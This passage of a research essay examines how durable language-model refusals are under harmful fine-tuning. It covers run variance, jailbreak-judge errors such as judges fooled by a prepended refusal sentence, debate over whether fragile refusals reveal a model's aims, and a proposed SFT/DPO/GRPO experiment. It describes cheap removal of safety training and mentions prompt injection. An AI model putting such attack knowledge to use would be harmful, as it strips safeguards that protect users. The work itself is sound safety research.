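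Variation between runs could have a large effect on the example. If the final ASR has a standard deviation of 10 points between runs, less than half the 22 points that Gong and colleagues saw in one of their attacks, then with one run per method the standard error of the difference rises from 3.9 to 14.7 points. A 10-point gap is then only 0.7 standard errors. Adding runs reduces the standard error much more than adding prompts does. With five runs per method the gap is about 1.4 standard errors, and with twenty it is about 2.

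Few studies report this kind of uncertainty. *EvalSafetyGap* (Ulurmak and Kurban, 2026) cites a review of 445 articles on benchmarks, which found that 16% of the articles used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results.

### Errors by the judge

A judge that treats the two methods' answers differently can create a false gap in ASR, and more runs would only make that gap look more certain. Suppose half of each model's answers are harmful, and the judge catches 90% of them. If it also wrongly flags 10% of the first model's safe answers and 30% of the second's, the measured ASRs are 50% and 60%, although the true rate is 50% for both.

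Judges' accuracy depends on which model's answers they are judging. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) collected 6,642 human labels for answers that four models gave under attack and compared them with the verdicts of four automatic judges. On a balanced subset, the judges did little better than chance. One judge was right about 45% of the time on Llama-3.1-8B's answers to direct requests and 58% of the time on a larger Gemma model's.

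These figures are worse than a typical study would face. People labelled only answers that another judge had already flagged as harmful, so the sample left out plain refusals, which are easy to judge. They considered only 1,437 of the 6,642 answers harmful. The researchers also didn't test models after harmful fine-tuning. But the finding that matters here is that errors vary with the model and the attack, because two training methods produce different models.

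The wording of refusals makes this worse. In *How Reliable Is Your Jailbreak Judge?*, Gao (2026) took 596 human-labelled answers and added one refusal sentence to the start of each harmful one. This changed the verdicts of general chat models acting as judges in 39% to 88% of cases. A classifier trained for the task changed at most 6.7% of its verdicts under this and similar surface changes. After an attack, a model with stock refusals might still apologise before giving harmful help. Some judges would count that as a refusal, so the model's refusals would seem to have survived the attack.

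Gao and *Coin Flip* both recommend multiplying the ASR by the judge's precision, the share of flagged answers that are truly harmful. In the example above, precision is 90% for the first model and 75% for the second, so both corrected ASRs are 45%. This removes the false gap, but it doesn't account for harmful answers that the judge missed. To apply the correction, a researcher needs people to label a sample of answers from models trained with each method, both before and after the attack.

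### What fragility says about a model's aims

Even with a perfect durability test, people would disagree about what the results mean. Some writers take the ease of removing refusals as a sign that good behaviour was never among the model's aims. For example, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's memo *AI Developers Have Very Limited Ability to Control AIs* argues that friendly personas don't suggest underlying friendliness, and notes that a few words can jailbreak every AI so far. Cameron Berg and Judd Rosenblatt of AE Studio wrote a popular version of this argument for the *Wall Street Journal*, which MindBlog's *The Monster Inside ChatGPT* (2025) reproduces. They report that twenty minutes and $10 on OpenAI's developer platform exposed disturbing tendencies beneath GPT-4o's safety training.

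The philosopher Raphaël Millière makes a more careful case in *Normative conflicts and shallow AI alignment* (2025), arguing that models remain vulnerable because attackers can exploit conflicts between norms such as helpfulness and harmlessness. In Millière's view, current training reinforces shallow behavioral dispositions without giving models the ability to reason about such conflicts. This claim is about a model's ability to handle conflicting norms, so it doesn't require the model to have hidden bad aims.

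The best argument for this side is that the damage spreads widely. Training on one prompt about fake news can't teach a model to help with fraud, harassment and weapons, so if the model becomes willing to help with all of them, the training must have removed something small that was holding back abilities it already had. According to this argument, an aim that really guided the model would be connected to much else that it does, and a few examples wouldn't remove it.

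But the argument also works in reverse. Guo, Chen and colleagues brought refusals back with 10 safety examples after harmless fine-tuning had removed them. By the same reasoning, compliance was never part of the model's aims either. Zhang, Li and colleagues also found effective training methods for both removing safety and restoring it, with ORPO the most effective for the first and DPO for the second. Small amounts of training can evidently move a model between refusing and complying, but this doesn't show that either behaviour is its true character.

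By contrast, Narayanan, Kapoor and Lazar argue in *Model alignment protects against accidental harms, not intentional ones* that it is irrelevant whether skilled attackers can defeat safety training. They say its main purpose is to protect ordinary users from unintended harm, and that anyone with a small budget can pay to have an open model retrained. They expect society to counter misuse by defending its likely targets, such as social media and software.

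Quintin Pope and Nora Belrose describe jailbreaks as a way of controlling AI. In the comments on Byrnes's *Thoughts on "AI is easy to control" by Pope & Belrose* (2023), Sam Marks questioned this claim, and someone replied that a human has to carry out the jailbreak. On this view, a successful attack shows that the model follows whoever influenced it last.

The strongest version of this position uses a likelihood ratio. If someone with the weights can train away nearly any behaviour, then removal is about equally likely whether the behaviour was central to the model or superficial, so successful removal is almost no evidence for either. Behaviour might even be easy to remove from a model that understands right and wrong well. *The AI Alignment Paradox*, an essay in *Communications of the ACM*, argues that a more virtuous model is easier to turn vicious, and one of its examples is an attacker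 who alters the model's internal state.

But harmless fine-tuning can weaken refusals without any attacker, as Stanford HAI (2024) warns in a policy brief. Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues add in *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* that most well-intentioned developers are probably unaware of this. This fragility does affect ordinary conduct. Narayanan and colleagues also limit their own argument, accepting that prompt injection, in which a malicious email or document instructs the model, is a serious risk for systems with access to private data, and that alignment will matter more as systems gain autonomy.

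Both sides make assumptions about whether ease of removal shows how well established a behaviour is, and researchers could test this. One experiment would use the same number of fine-tuning examples to attack refusals and, separately, a behaviour that everyone regards as well established, such as answering in the language of the question. The first side's inference would fail if ten examples removed both behaviours, and would gain support if they removed only refusals. Another experiment would check whether models with more durable refusals also behave better in unfamiliar situations when nobody is attacking them. Without such a link, a finding that preference training doubles the number of examples an attack needs would be useful to people who release open models, but it would be little evidence of what those models are trying to do.

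### An experiment that could separate the hypotheses

A suitable experiment would test every combination of training method, set of refusals and attack budget. It would start by giving one base model of about 8 billion parameters a short round of SFT on ordinary instructions, without any refusals. Copies of that model would then learn to refuse the same requests, each through SFT, DPO or GRPO.

Each method would use three kinds of data: stock refusals, natural refusals written for each request, and stock refusals that follow a harmful beginning. DPO would use these refusals as preferred answers. For GRPO, the reward would favour the assigned wording, and in the third condition some answers would start from harmful text, as in RECAP. Five safety-training runs for each of the nine combinations would produce 45 models.

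The attacker would fine-tune every model on 3, 10, 30, 100 or 300 harmful examples, with three random seeds for each budget, for a total of 675 attacks. The experimenters would measure the ASR on 330 requests before each attack and frequently during it, and have people check a sample of the judge's verdicts for each combination. *Badllama 3* estimates that removing the safety training of an 8-billion-parameter model costs less than $0.50, so the attacks would cost under $340. Safety training and judging would cost more.

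The main result would be the number of examples needed to reach an ASR of 50%. The table shows what a pure version of each hypothesis predicts, using invented values, with SFT first and preference training second.

| Refusals in training | Depth hypothesis | Shortcut hypothesis | Data hypothesis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stock | 10 and 30 | 10 and 10 | 10 and 10 |
| Natural | 10 and 30 | 10 and 10 | 30 and 30 |
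| Stock, after a harmful beginning | 30 and 30 | 30 and 30 | 30 and 30 |

The last row checks whether the experiment can detect a difference at all; it doesn't separate the hypotheses. Recovery examples have already shown some benefit against harmful fine-tuning, so if they made no difference here, the attack would be too strong or the measurements too noisy. Equal results in the other rows would then be weak evidence that there is no difference.

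If the number of examples needed typically varies by a factor of two between runs of the same method, a threefold difference between two combinations would be about 2.5 standard errors with five runs each. The test would miss a 20% difference, but a difference that small would matter little to an attacker.

Two additions would make the results easier to interpret. The first is to repeat the experiment with refusals included in the initial round of SFT, as they are in most real pipelines. The toy case predicts that this would shrink any advantage of GRPO. The second is to train another set of models by SFT on refusals written by the finished GRPO models. If GRPO's refusals outlast those from ordinary SFT but not those from SFT on GRPO's text, the advantage comes from the text that online training produces. If they outlast both, the depth hypothesis would have its first direct support under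 harmful fine-tuning.
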